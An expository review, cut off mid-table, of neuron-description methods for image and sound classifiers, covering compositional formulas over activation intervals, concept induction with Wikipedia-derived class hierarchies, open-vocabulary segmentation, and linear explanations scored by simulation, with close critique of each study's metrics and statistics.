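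Suppose an image has 100 pixels in the interval. Attribute A covers 80 pixels, including 40 in the interval. Attribute B covers 60 pixels, including 30 in the interval. The enclosing rectangles of A and B share 20 pixels.

- At most 40 + 30 = 70 of the formula's pixels are in the interval.
- A and B share at most 20 pixels, so together they cover at least 80 + 60 − 20 = 120.
- The union of the interval and the formula has at least 100 + 120 − 70 = 150 pixels.
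- The index is therefore at most 70/150, or 0.47.

Without the rectangles, B's region might lie entirely within A's, and the limit would be 70/110, or 0.64. The inner rectangles similarly tighten the limit for AND, because two regions must share at least the pixels where their inner rectangles overlap. For a whole dataset, MMESH divides the total overlap across all images by the total union.

Over 100 neurons, the search calculated the exact index of only 129 formulas per neuron on average, compared with 39,656 without a heuristic and 5,990 with a heuristic that uses the overlaps but not the rectangles. The number varied widely between neurons, and the standard deviation of 712 implies that at least one neuron required about 4,000. The time per neuron fell to less than two minutes. La Rosa and colleagues made these measurements on the top 0.5 percent of activations, so the larger intervals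 may take longer.

MMESH never underestimates a formula's index, so it finds the same best formula as an ordinary beam search. It can't recover formulas that the beam misses, a problem La Rosa and Gilpin later solved with their exact search.

### What the other measures add to the Jaccard index

La Rosa and colleagues argue that no single measure is enough to judge a formula, so they use several others alongside the Jaccard index:

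- **Activation coverage** is the share of the interval's pixels for which the formula is true, in other words recall. A low index can mean that the formula misses many activations or that it is true of too many other pixels, and activation coverage distinguishes the two. In the earlier example of a top interval that falls entirely on walls, "wall" has an activation coverage of 1 despite its low index.
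- **Sample coverage** is the share of images containing the formula's attributes in which the neuron is in the interval on at least one of the formula's pixels. It corrects for labels that cover a whole image. In the earlier bullring example, it is 1 although the index is only 0.2.
- **Explanation coverage** starts from the neuron instead. Of the images in which the neuron is in the interval somewhere, it is the share in which the formula is true of at least one of those pixels.
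- **Label masking** tests whether the attributes are enough to activate the neuron. The researchers hide everything in an image except the formula's pixels, run the network again and compare the new activations with the original ones. If a neuron described as "boat" actually responds to the water around boats, hiding the water should change its activations.

They also report precision, under the name "detection accuracy", which Makinwa and colleagues had used for sample coverage.

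Label masking is the only one of these measures that changes the input. Its weakness is that it compares activations by cosine similarity, which depends on their pattern and not their size. If hiding the background halved every activation, the score would still be a perfect 1, although the neuron might have dropped into a lower interval. La Rosa and colleagues also tried a version that accounts for size, but found its scores hard to compare between neurons.

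None of these measures works well as the sole target of the search. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* reports that maximising precision instead of the Jaccard index raised average precision from 0.20 to 0.68, but reduced both the index and activation coverage to 0.01. Maximising activation coverage leads to formulas made of common colours.

### The lowest intervals have the best scores and the emptiest formulas

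The table shows the averages for the ResNet-18, with Mu and Andreas's interval for comparison.

| Interval | Jaccard index | Precision | Activation coverage | Sample coverage | Explanation coverage | Label masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
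| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Top 0.5 percent | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The lowest interval has the best descriptions by almost every measure, but its formulas are typically lists such as "black OR blue OR grey", and many neurons share the same few. To find out why, La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, and all five intervals received formulas of this kind. They therefore call these formulas "default labels", meaning the ones the search returns when activations are random. They call an interval "unspecialised" if its whole formula is a default label.

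Chance could produce both the formulas and their scores. If the lowest interval covered 34 percent of all pixels and an unrelated formula covered 54 percent, the expected precision would be 0.34, the activation coverage 0.54 and the Jaccard index 0.26, almost exactly the averages in the table. With so large an interval, a formula can get a high index by chance if it covers as many pixels as possible, as a list of common colours does. Sample coverage and label masking don't reveal the problem either, because a formula that covers half of an image nearly always overlaps with the interval somewhere and leaves much of the image visible.

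La Rosa and colleagues counted unspecialised intervals for 128 neurons in each of two networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161. The ResNet-18 layer they studied uses ReLU, while the DenseNet-161 layer doesn't and can have negative activations.

| Network | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 | Interval 4 | Interval 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

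In both networks, the unspecialised intervals are around zero. For DenseNet-161, these are in the middle of the range, and strongly negative activations have specific formulas nearly as often as strongly positive ones. A method restricted to the highest activations would miss the negative ones.

The specific formulas in the higher intervals are more credible because the search didn't produce such formulas from the random activations of untrained networks. The description of neuron 9 in the dementia classifier lacked this control.

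It is less certain that low activations have no meaning. La Rosa and colleagues interpret an unspecialised interval as one in which the neuron either recognises nothing specific or actively ignores what is there. But if the interval covers a third of the pixels, a small object can't win the search even if the neuron's activation always falls in that interval where the object appears, as in the first table of this section. Activations near zero are probably the most common in both networks, so the intervals around zero would also cover the most pixels. One could distinguish between the two explanations by randomly sampling as many pixels from the lowest interval as there are in the highest, then repeating the search.

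The default labels also inflate the overall results. The average index over all five intervals is 0.15, nearly twice the 0.08 for the top 0.5 percent, but La Rosa and colleagues point out that the two lowest intervals account for much of the difference. Without them, the average is about 0.10. So formulas for middle and high activations fit about as well as those for the top 0.5 percent, which is a good reason not to ignore these activations.

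### From general to specific

In the ReLU networks, the formulas tend to become more specific as activations rise, which La Rosa and colleagues call "progressive specialisation". In their example, neuron 455 of the ResNet-18, the formulas describe streets in increasingly specific contexts from one interval to the next. More generally, the lower intervals tend to match scenes, buildings or sky, the middle ones combine such general attributes with more complex ones, and the highest match smaller foreground objects. Low activations often surround high ones in the image.

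A description of only the top interval for neuron 455 would be too narrow. It would name one kind of street, and a reader might conclude that the neuron does not respond to other kinds, when it responds to them less strongly.

But enlarging the activation maps could by itself produce some of this pattern. The ResNet-18's last maps have only 7 by 7 positions for an image of standard size, and the method fills in the values between them. If one position has an activation of 10 and its neighbour has 0, the pixels in between get values from 10 down to 0. The pixels in the middle and low intervals then form rings around the object, and the formulas for these intervals describe whatever usually surrounds it, even if the neuron doesn't respond to the surroundings. Formulas for large intervals also tend to contain common attributes, which adds to this effect.

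La Rosa and colleagues support progressive specialisation with examples and their own reading of the formulas but don't measure it, so we can't tell how much of it remains after accounting for these effects. Pictures of the surroundings without the object would be a good test. If pictures of empty streets still put neuron 455 in its middle intervals, it responds to streets in general.

Other neurons have no common theme. Neuron 368 matches windmills in one interval, closets in another and amusement parks in a third. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that, excluding default labels, only about 15 percent had related attributes across all their intervals. Mu and Andreas had found related attributes in 69 percent of neurons for the top interval alone.

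This drop is less dramatic than it looks, because a neuron now has to pass several judgements instead of one. If four intervals each had an independent 69 percent chance of a coherent formula, only 23 percent of neurons would pass, even before requiring the four formulas to be related. The judgements are also subjective, as La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a neuron that looks coherent at its highest activations may not be coherent at lower ones.

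Five formulas of three attributes each are a lot to read for one neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that a weighted sum of attributes can be about as complete and much simpler, because it predicts the activation directly and needs no intervals. This seems to suit neuron 455, where any street could add a little to the predicted activation and a specific kind of street could add more.

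### How many intervals, and where to divide them

La Rosa and colleagues also tried ten and fifteen intervals per neuron, on 50 neurons.

| Intervals per neuron | Jaccard index | Precision | Activation coverage | Sample coverage | Label masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

They chose five intervals partly because the scores are higher, but most of the drop in the index with more intervals comes from making the intervals narrower. Suppose we cut each of the five intervals in half and keep its formula for both halves. Activation coverage stays at about 0.34, precision halves to about 0.105, and the index falls to 0.09, the same as in the table. Cutting the intervals into thirds gives 0.06, close to the observed 0.07. The lower scores therefore don't show that the descriptions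 got worse.

Repeated formulas are a better reason to use few intervals. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* reports that with many clusters, 75 percent of the formulas are repeated in neighbouring intervals, so the extra boundaries mostly don't separate anything that the attributes can express. Fifteen intervals also take three times as long as five. The published comparison starts at five, so it doesn't show whether three would be enough.

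La Rosa and colleagues prefer to set the interval boundaries by clustering the activations rather than by a fixed division, such as one by percentiles. A fixed boundary might, for example, split the activations for cars between two intervals. Each interval would then overlap with only some of the car pixels, and another attribute might score higher than "car" in both.

K-means can't reliably prevent this, because it uses only the activations and not what the images show. It places each boundary halfway between two neighbouring centres, whether or not the attributes change there. If the activations thin out gradually from zero upwards, K-means makes narrow intervals where activations are common and wide ones where they are rare. La Rosa and colleagues used it largely because more sophisticated algorithms would have needed too much time or memory, and they suggest developing a clustering algorithm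 for this purpose.

ExItNeRdoM, the method applied to the dementia classifier, uses equal-width bins that don't follow the attributes either, but it can correct a badly placed boundary by joining bins with OR. Clustered Compositional Explanations has no step for joining intervals, so two neighbouring intervals remain separate even if they receive the same formula.

The rule that sets the width of those bins would also be impractical for images, because it produces more bins as the number of activations grows. For a neuron whose activations span five interquartile ranges, it gives about 16 bins with 275 patients and 250 with a million activations, and each bin would need its own search. K-means keeps the number at five however large the dataset is, but the researcher has to choose it.

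## Scene and sound classifiers: descriptions from larger vocabularies

A search can combine only the attributes it is given, and Broden lacks some that neurons seem to respond to, such as vertical rails. To supply more attributes, one group of researchers links the objects in each image to a large hierarchy of classes derived from Wikipedia. Another group uses a second neural network to mark any attribute that a user names.

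### Concept induction

Concept induction takes a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and some background knowledge, and looks for a class that includes the positives and excludes the negatives. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, apply it to a ResNet50V2 that sorts photographs into ten types of scene, such as bedroom, kitchen and street. The network classifies 86 percent of the validation images correctly. They describe the 64 neurons in the layer before the output, one at a time:

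1. Run 1,370 images from ADE20K through the network and find the neuron's highest activation.
2. Put the images that reach at least 80 percent of this maximum in the positive set and those that reach at most 20 percent in the negative set. Leave out the rest.
3. Link each image to the hierarchy, which has about two million classes, by matching the names of the objects it shows to classes with the same name.
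4. Search for the class, or combination of classes, that best separates the two sets.

ECII, the program for the last step, uses description logic, a formal language for classes and the relations between them. If the hierarchy lists cats under animals, ECII can infer that an image labeled "cat" also shows an animal. ECII is approximate. A more exact program, DL-Learner, can take over two hours for a single run, according to *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023).

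That earlier paper also tried other ways of dividing the images, such as splitting them at 50 percent of the neuron's maximum activation, with no gap. For neuron 5 of that network, the 50 best results then contained only 15 different words, including "ceiling", "chair", "floor" and "window", which would fit almost any room. The later thresholds make the two sets more distinct but leave out the middle of the neuron's range.

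### A score that favours rare attributes

ECII ranks its results by coverage:

coverage = (positives for which the formula is true + negatives for which it is false) / all positives and negatives

Unlike the Jaccard index, coverage counts inputs that have neither the attribute nor a high activation as correct. Suppose a neuron has 10 positive and 1,000 negative images. A formula that is true of no image has a coverage of 1,000/1,010, or 0.99, although its Jaccard index is 0.

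So high coverage is weak evidence that a label fits its neuron. Fourteen neurons were inactive for every image, and the other 50 all received a label with a coverage above 0.96. Neuron 60's label, "paper towels AND jar", has a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures that Dalal and colleagues retrieved for it activated the neuron.

Coverage probably also explains why most of the labels are narrow object names. A rare object appears in almost none of the negative images, while a broad class such as "furniture" would include many of them. This puts the general classes added by the hierarchy at a disadvantage, and makes the effective vocabulary much smaller than two million.

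### Neuron 1 and pictures of crosswalks

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), neuron 1 has a maximum activation of 10.90. Its positive images are those that activate it to at least 80% of that maximum (8.72), and its negative images are those that activate it to at most 20% (2.18). The best label for the neuron was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994, although some of the positive images may not show a crosswalk.

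To test the label, Dalal and colleagues retrieved 233 pictures from Google Images with the search term "cross_walk". They used 186 of these for a first check, and 165 (89 percent) activated the neuron, compared with 29 percent of the pictures retrieved for other labels. They consider a label confirmed if more than 80 percent of its own pictures activate the neuron.

They then ran a Mann-Whitney U test on the remaining 47 pictures. This test ranks all the activations and checks whether those for one group tend to be higher. The mean activation was 4.17 for the crosswalk pictures and 0.67 for the others, and the test gave a p-value below 0.00001.

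The check must have counted any activation above zero, although the 2023 paper says that "activate" here means reaching 80 percent of the maximum. If 91 percent of the 47 pictures had reached 8.72, as the paper reports, their mean would have been at least 7.9. The later error analysis gives nearly the same percentages for any activation above zero.

The search and the test concern different intervals. The search was for a description of activations above 8.72, while the test shows that crosswalk pictures usually bring the activation above zero. The median activation for the 47 pictures was 4.13, which is in the middle range that the search left out, so at least half of the pictures fell well short of the interval the label was supposed to describe.

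Most of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate the neuron are computer-generated, and one shows mainly sky and a sign. The neuron also activated for pictures from other searches, such as "central reservation" and "fire hydrant". These pictures show streets, and some may well contain a crosswalk. Search results are also unreliable labels. For example, Dalal and colleagues found that a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name.

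Neuron 1 may respond to streets in general rather than to crosswalks. Dalal and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4 to suggest labels from the object names in positive and negative images, and it suggested "street scene" for this neuron. Pictures retrieved for this label activated the neuron 92 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for other pictures, so the label does about as well as "crosswalk". Removing the crosswalk from photographs of streets would help show which of the two the neuron responds to.

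### Neuron 43 and a test that almost any picture passes

Neuron 43 has the label "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway. The neuron is active for 96 percent of the pictures retrieved for this label, but also for 85 percent of all the other pictures and 99 percent of those of mountains. Its activation is therefore almost no evidence that a picture shows a central reservation.

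The label still counts as confirmed, because the 80 percent rule doesn't take the other pictures into account. It also passes the Mann-Whitney test, with a mean of 7.43 for central reservations and 3.71 for the rest. Both results are correct, but they show only that central reservations tend to activate the neuron more strongly than the average picture does. A higher interval would be a better basis for the description, because only 20 percent of the unrelated pictures exceed 40 percent of the neuron's maximum, and only 3 percent exceed 60 percent.

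The same rule rejects some neurons that are more selective. Neuron 23, labelled "fire escape", is active for 61 percent of the fire escape pictures and 18 percent of the others. That difference is much larger than neuron 43's, but the rule rejects neuron 23 because too few fire escape pictures activate it.

### Did the larger vocabulary help?

All 50 labels had nearly perfect coverage, but tests on fresh images confirmed only 20 of them. Of those 20, 19 passed the Mann-Whitney test. The exception was "building" for neuron 0, which was active for 81 percent of the building pictures and 73 percent of the others.

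Dalal and colleagues compared these results with labels from two other sources. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to choose among 20,000 common English words, produced eight labels that passed. GPT-4's labels passed for 25 neurons, more than concept induction's did. However, many of these neurons share a label such as "living room" or "street scene", while the labels from concept induction are nearly all different. Dalal and colleagues see this variety as an advantage.

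Varied labels are useful only if they mark real distinctions. Neuron 3 is labelled "night table" by concept induction and "bedroom" by GPT-4, and both labels passed. But the neuron's mean activation was 2.52 for night table pictures and 4.70 for bedroom pictures, which suggests that it responds more to the room than to this piece of furniture. That would make sense for a neuron just before the output of a network that has to recognise bedrooms. Concept induction had little chance of finding "bedroom" among the hierarchy's two million classes, because Dalal and colleagues linked images to the hierarchy only through the objects in them, not through the type of scene.

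### Error margins

Dalal and colleagues later gave each label an error margin, which is the percentage of pictures without the attribute that still push the neuron above a certain fraction of its maximum activation. They calculated the margins from Google pictures, then tested them on 1,050 ADE20K images, for which they paid online workers to add missing labels. If a margin is reliable, the percentage on ADE20K should not exceed it.

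| | Above 0 | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, "crosswalk": margin | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Neuron 1, "crosswalk": ADE20K | 21.5% | 16.4% | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| Neuron 43, "central reservation": margin | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Neuron 43, "central reservation": ADE20K | 44.9% | 34.3% | 14.9% | 3.8% |
| Labels that exceed their margin on ADE20K | 5 of 33 | 5 of 33 | 15 of 33 | 18 of 33 |

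Dalal and colleagues conclude from the lower overall percentages on ADE20K that the margins hold. But someone who relies on the margin for "crosswalk" needs it to hold for that label, and at the 40 percent threshold the true figure was six times as high. The last row, counted from their published percentages, shows that the margins fail most often at the highest activations, where they would be most useful. Their test for the 60 percent threshold gave a p-value of 0.058, which they treat as significant although it isn't at the usual level.

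They also misinterpret the margin. For neuron 62 and the label "buffet", the margin at 20 percent of the maximum is 12.4 percent, which means that the neuron exceeds the threshold for 12.4 percent of pictures without a buffet. They take it to mean that a buffet is present in all but about 12.4 percent of the cases where the neuron exceeds the threshold.

These can be very different. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet. About 123 of the other 990 would exceed the threshold, so even if all 10 buffet pictures did too, more than nine out of ten detections would be wrong. The error rate depends on how common buffets are, which the margin doesn't account for.

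Requiring several neurons to be active at once reduces false detections. Neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", is active for 55 percent of the pictures retrieved for other things. All four neurons associated with skyscrapers are active together for only 13 percent of those pictures, and for 3 percent on ADE20K. However, the combination detects only 81 percent of the skyscraper pictures, compared with 99 percent for neuron 22 alone.

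### Sixteen tags for sound

The same approach can work with a much smaller vocabulary. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (Das and Hitzler, 2026) applies concept induction to two small sound classifiers, one for five genres of music and one for five instruments. Each receives 57 measurements of a three-second recording, such as its tempo and average energy, and has 32 neurons in its last hidden layer. The genre classifier is 94 percent accurate and the instrument classifier is 81 percent accurate.

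Das and Hitzler made 16 tags from eight of the measurements, because recordings don't come with a list of visible objects. For example, a recording in the lowest quarter for energy is "soft", one in the highest quarter is "loud", and one in the middle half gets neither tag. With so few attributes and no hierarchy, they could use DL-Learner, which found formulas such as "bright AND NOT rich" for neuron 9 of the genre network.

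Positive recordings are those on which the neuron reaches at least 60 percent of its maximum, and negative recordings are those on which it reaches at most 20 percent. The search ignores the recordings in between. This makes the two sets easier to separate, but a formula can be true of any number of the ignored recordings without lowering its score. On new recordings, the formula is tested on whether it predicts that the neuron reaches 60 percent of its maximum, so every recording in the middle range that fits the formula counts as an error. A formula that fits perfectly in the search can therefore fail the test even if the neuron's behaviour hasn't changed.

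This may be one reason why most formulas failed. Das and Hitzler confirmed a formula if at least half of the matching recordings reached the threshold, then compared the activations of matching and other recordings with the Mann-Whitney test:

| Network | Active neurons | Confirmed | Passed the Mann-Whitney test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genres | 32 | 9 | 7 |
| Instruments | 28 | 10 | 9 |

This test is better than the scene classifier's in one respect, since it uses an interval similar to the one used in the search. But each percentage comes from only ten recordings. If five of the ten reach the threshold, the true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent, so many neurons could fall on the other side of the 50 percent line with another sample.

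Das and Hitzler call their success rates of 22 and 28 percent of all 32 neurons comparable to the scene classifier's 30 percent. But the scene classifier's labels had to meet a higher percentage at a much lower level of activation, so the figures don't measure the same thing. The tags also come directly from the network's input, so it is less surprising that some neurons follow combinations of them than it would be for attributes the network had to derive.

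### Open-vocabulary formulas

Concept induction needs to know only which objects an image contains. Mu and Andreas's compositional search also needs to know where the objects are, and people have outlined objects by hand in only a few datasets. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a neural network to draw the outlines instead.

The user writes a list of attributes. An open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can mark regions that match a written phrase, then assigns every pixel of every image to one attribute on the list. If the user wants several levels of detail, such as whole birds and parts of birds, the model repeats this with a separate list for each level. The remaining steps are the same as in Clustered Compositional Explanations, with five activation intervals per neuron.

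La Rosa and Gilpin first tried this on the scene classifier from the previous section, with the same attribute names people had used to label ADE20K. The average Jaccard index for the highest interval was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. For the lowest interval, it was 0.212 and 0.219, respectively. They conclude that switching to machine-made outlines doesn't noticeably reduce the quality of the descriptions.

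The scores alone can't establish this, because each method measures its formulas against its own outlines. An error in the model's outlines could even raise the index if the neuron makes the same error. Comparing the formulas is more informative. The two methods agreed on 86 percent of the attributes in the lowest interval but only 56 percent in the highest.

Some of the disagreements are harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same kind of object, but others are not. For instance, the segmentation model often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. About 19 percent of the attributes had been replaced by ones that rarely or never appear in the same images, which suggests a real difference in meaning.

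### What the method gained on birds

Larger vocabularies mainly help networks whose subject has no suitable pixel labels. La Rosa and Gilpin used a ResNet50 that identifies bird species and wrote lists that included species, colours, shapes and parts of birds. With these lists, the average index for the highest interval was 0.077, compared with 0.029 with a segmentation model limited to its training categories. With the segmentation model, the descriptions were often only "bird" or "animal".

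They also described the same network with ADE20K's human labels. This produced "pool table" for one neuron, with an index of 0.328, and "car" for another, with 0.22. These are some of the highest scores in the study, and the neurons may really respond to such objects in ADE20K's photographs. But the network is meant for images of birds, so formulas based on those photographs don't explain what the neurons do in normal use, however large and accurate the set of labels is.

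La Rosa and Gilpin then asked 100 people to judge descriptions of the highest intervals and excluded three who answered too quickly. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), the participants rated how many of a description's attributes appeared in the highlighted regions, had the right level of detail and were relevant to the network's task.

| Network | Source of the outlines | Appears in the regions | Level of detail | Relevance |
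|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | People | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Model with fixed categories | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Open-vocabulary model | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | People, on ADE20K images | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Model with fixed categories | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Open-vocabulary model | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For scenes, the ratings of the human and open-vocabulary outlines do not differ significantly. For birds, the large gain is in relevance, which depends more on the list than on the neuron. Almost any description made of bird species and bird parts would seem relevant to identifying birds, even if it belonged to a different neuron. Giving raters some descriptions swapped between neurons would have tested this.

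Raters scored the fixed categories higher on whether the attributes appear in the highlighted regions, at 3.83 against 3.32. "Bird" is correct for any picture of a bird, and La Rosa and Gilpin note that the raters were reluctant to give it a low score even when only a wing was highlighted. The methods also described different neurons, 20 per method and network, so some of the differences may come from the neurons themselves.

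### How the segmentation model's errors enter the description

Suppose a neuron is in its highest interval for exactly the 100 pixels that show a tank. If the model marks 80 of these as "tank" and also marks 40 other pixels as "tank", the correct description has an index of 80/140, or 0.57. If it instead marks all 100 as "arcade machine", and no other pixels, the wrong description has a perfect index of 1. Random errors usually lower the index of a correct description, but consistent errors can give a high index to a description that names the wrong attribute.

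Gaps in the list cause errors of the second kind. The model has to assign every pixel to an attribute, so if an image contains an object that isn't on the list, the object's pixels go to another attribute. Adding "background" or "other" helps only if the model learned to use such a category in training. Overlapping names also cause problems. If one list contains both "animal" and "cat", the model has to assign each cat to only one of them, although both are correct. La Rosa and Gilpin recommend putting such names on separate lists.

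Users can correct the attribute list when a description looks wrong. Neuron 1 of the scene classifier seemed to respond to shop windows, but ADE20K has no such label, so the search returned "trade name", with an index of 0.093. After La Rosa and Gilpin added terms for shops and shop windows, the new formula included those terms and had a higher index. They argue that adding attributes can't make a description unfaithful, because the search would discard any that don't match the neuron. This argument holds only if the model marks the new attributes correctly. Adding a name can also change the outlines of every other attribute on the list, so users may need to recheck the formulas for other neurons.

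Patterns are especially difficult for the segmentation models, which learned from phrases such as "a photo of a cat" that suit objects much better than stripes or rails. The vertical rails that Broden has no label for might therefore remain hard to find even after someone adds them to the vocabulary.

La Rosa and Gilpin repeated their experiments with four other segmentation models and found broadly similar scores for scenes. But for the highest interval on birds, the average index ranged from 0.042 to 0.077, and they had refined the list for the model that scored best. They don't report how often two models lead to the same formula for a neuron, which would measure more directly how much the description depends on the segmentation model.

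## Image classifiers: how much of a neuron's effect its highest activations carry

The formulas in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* cover a neuron's whole range of activations, but they don't show whether the lower activations affect the network's output. If the lower activations had no effect, describing the top interval would be enough. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested this on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using the dataset's 50,000 validation images.

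### Measuring the share

The measurement has four steps for each neuron:

1. Run every image through the network. Record whether the answer is correct and how large the loss is. The loss is higher the less probability the network gives to the correct class.
2. Set the neuron's activation to zero and run every image again.
3. Calculate the neuron's impact on each image from the changes in correctness and loss.
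4. Rank the images by the neuron's average activation over its map, and add up the impacts from the top of the ranking.

The impact on one image is

impact = ½ · (correct answers lost / all correct answers + rise in loss / total loss)

Suppose the network classifies 40,000 images correctly and its losses add up to 50,000. If removing the neuron makes one correct answer wrong and raises the loss on that image by 0.5, the impact is ½ · (1/40,000 + 0.5/50,000) = 0.0000175. A negative impact means the network does better on an image without the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng ignore the sign when they add up the impacts, so harmful effects count as much as helpful ones.

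The table shows the average share of a neuron's total impact that comes from its highest-activating images. If every image mattered equally, each share would equal the percentage in the first column.

| Highest-activating images | First layer | Last block of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
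| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The first two rows match common practice. MILAN, which trains a network to write descriptions of neurons, uses the 15 highest-activating images, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. Their descriptions are therefore based on images that carry 0.3 and 1.5 percent of the average neuron's impact, respectively.

These shares are small mainly because they come from so few images. Each of the top 15 images has almost nine times the impact of an average image. Oikarinen and Weng write that the impact is spread "quite evenly across all inputs". This is true of the first layer, but in the last block the less active half of the images accounts for only about 15 percent of the impact.

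They give no figure for the top 0.5 percent, the interval that Bau and colleagues and Mu and Andreas describe. Interpolating between the rows suggests about 4 percent for the last block. But that interval is 0.5 percent of all positions, not of all images. Each image has 49 positions, so the interval could include positions from up to a quarter of the images, and the share for the earlier formulas may be considerably higher.

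Setting the activation to zero may also exaggerate the importance of ordinary activations. If a neuron had an activation of 0.4 for every image, removing it would change the output for every image, even though its activation can't distinguish one image from another. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average would exclude this constant effect from the measurement. Oikarinen and Weng do this when they score descriptions, but not here. The table is good evidence that the top images account for less than half of the effect, but weaker evidence that the rest depends on anything a description could name.

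### Snow at the top, dogs below

To see what neurons respond to at lower activations, Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to a neuron's maximum into eight equal intervals and counted the classes in each. Neuron 136 in the last block responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, which the top interval alone would give no reason to expect. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout, but to different kinds in different intervals. The label "bird" would predict its lower activations fairly well, unlike the name of the species in the top interval.

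The highest of these intervals contain very few images. For one example neuron, the maximum activation is 7.84, but only 0.1 percent of images exceed 4.59 and 10 percent exceed 1.13. A neuron's top images can therefore look consistent even though nearly all the images it responds to produce lower activations.

Class counts can mislead in the lower intervals. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so any interval with many images will include some dogs. A weighted sum of attributes can directly estimate what matters, which is whether dogs have higher activations than other images.

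### A weighted sum of attributes

Oikarinen and Weng call their descriptions "linear explanations". Each one predicts the activation for an image x:

predicted activation = w₀ + w₁ · P(attribute 1 | x) + w₂ · P(attribute 2 | x) + …

P is the probability that the image has the attribute, and each weight w says how much the attribute adds. One neuron in the last block has the description

0.44 + 4.02 · seafood + 3.81 · crustacean + 3.47 · wind instrument

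For a picture that certainly shows a wind instrument and neither of the other two, the predicted activation is 0.44 + 3.47 = 3.91. CLIP-Dissect labels the same neuron "lobster". Network Dissection labels it "hand" and MILAN labels it "human hands", presumably because people in the pictures are holding the instruments.

The probabilities can come from two sources. In the "label" version, they are 1 or 0 according to the dataset's own class labels and broader classes such as "bird". The other version uses SigLIP, a model that converts images and phrases into vectors and compares them:

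P(attribute | x) = σ(a · (t · v + b))

Here t is the vector for the attribute's name, v is the vector for the image, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng choose a and b so that the probabilities fit ImageNet's labels as well as possible. Each attribute gets its own probability, so an image can have several attributes at once. The 8,438 attributes in the vocabulary are class names, Broden's labels and common nouns.

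They use 70 percent of the images to fit the weights, 10 percent to make choices along the way and 20 percent for the final test. The first fit minimises

Σ (predicted − actual activation)² + λ · (0.99 · Σ|w| + 0.005 · Σw²)

The second part penalises large weights. Its first term, the sum of absolute values, pushes many of them to exactly zero, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. This still leaves too many attributes to read, so a second step builds a short list:

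1. Take the ten attributes with the highest weights that are not yet on the list.
2. Add each one to the list in turn, refit the weights without the penalty and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual activations on the 10 percent set.
3. Keep the attribute that raises the correlation most.
4. Repeat until the list has ten attributes or no attribute raises the correlation by at least 0.02.

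For ResNet-50, the descriptions average 4.7 attributes per neuron and take about four seconds to find once SigLIP has processed the images. The second step makes little difference to accuracy, since keeping the five highest weights gives almost the same score, but it gives simple neurons shorter descriptions.

### Scoring by simulation

A good description should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict its activations. Researchers at OpenAI introduced a test of this, called simulation, for language models in 2023. For images, Oikarinen and Weng give the description to a second, larger SigLIP model, which estimates the attributes' probabilities for 10,000 unseen images. The weighted sum of these probabilities is the simulated activation. A one-word label is treated as a sum with a single attribute.

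One score is the correlation between simulated and real activations. The other replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much this disturbs the network:

ablation score = 1 − (total change in loss with simulated activations / total change in loss with the neuron's average activation)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and a description no more useful than the average scores 0. Oikarinen and Weng rescale the simulated activations to the size of the real ones before the test.

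The next table gives average correlations for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, an image network with a different design. The figures for formulas come from *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group. That study includes INVERT, a method that builds formulas from a dataset's class labels.

| Description | Attributes per neuron | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
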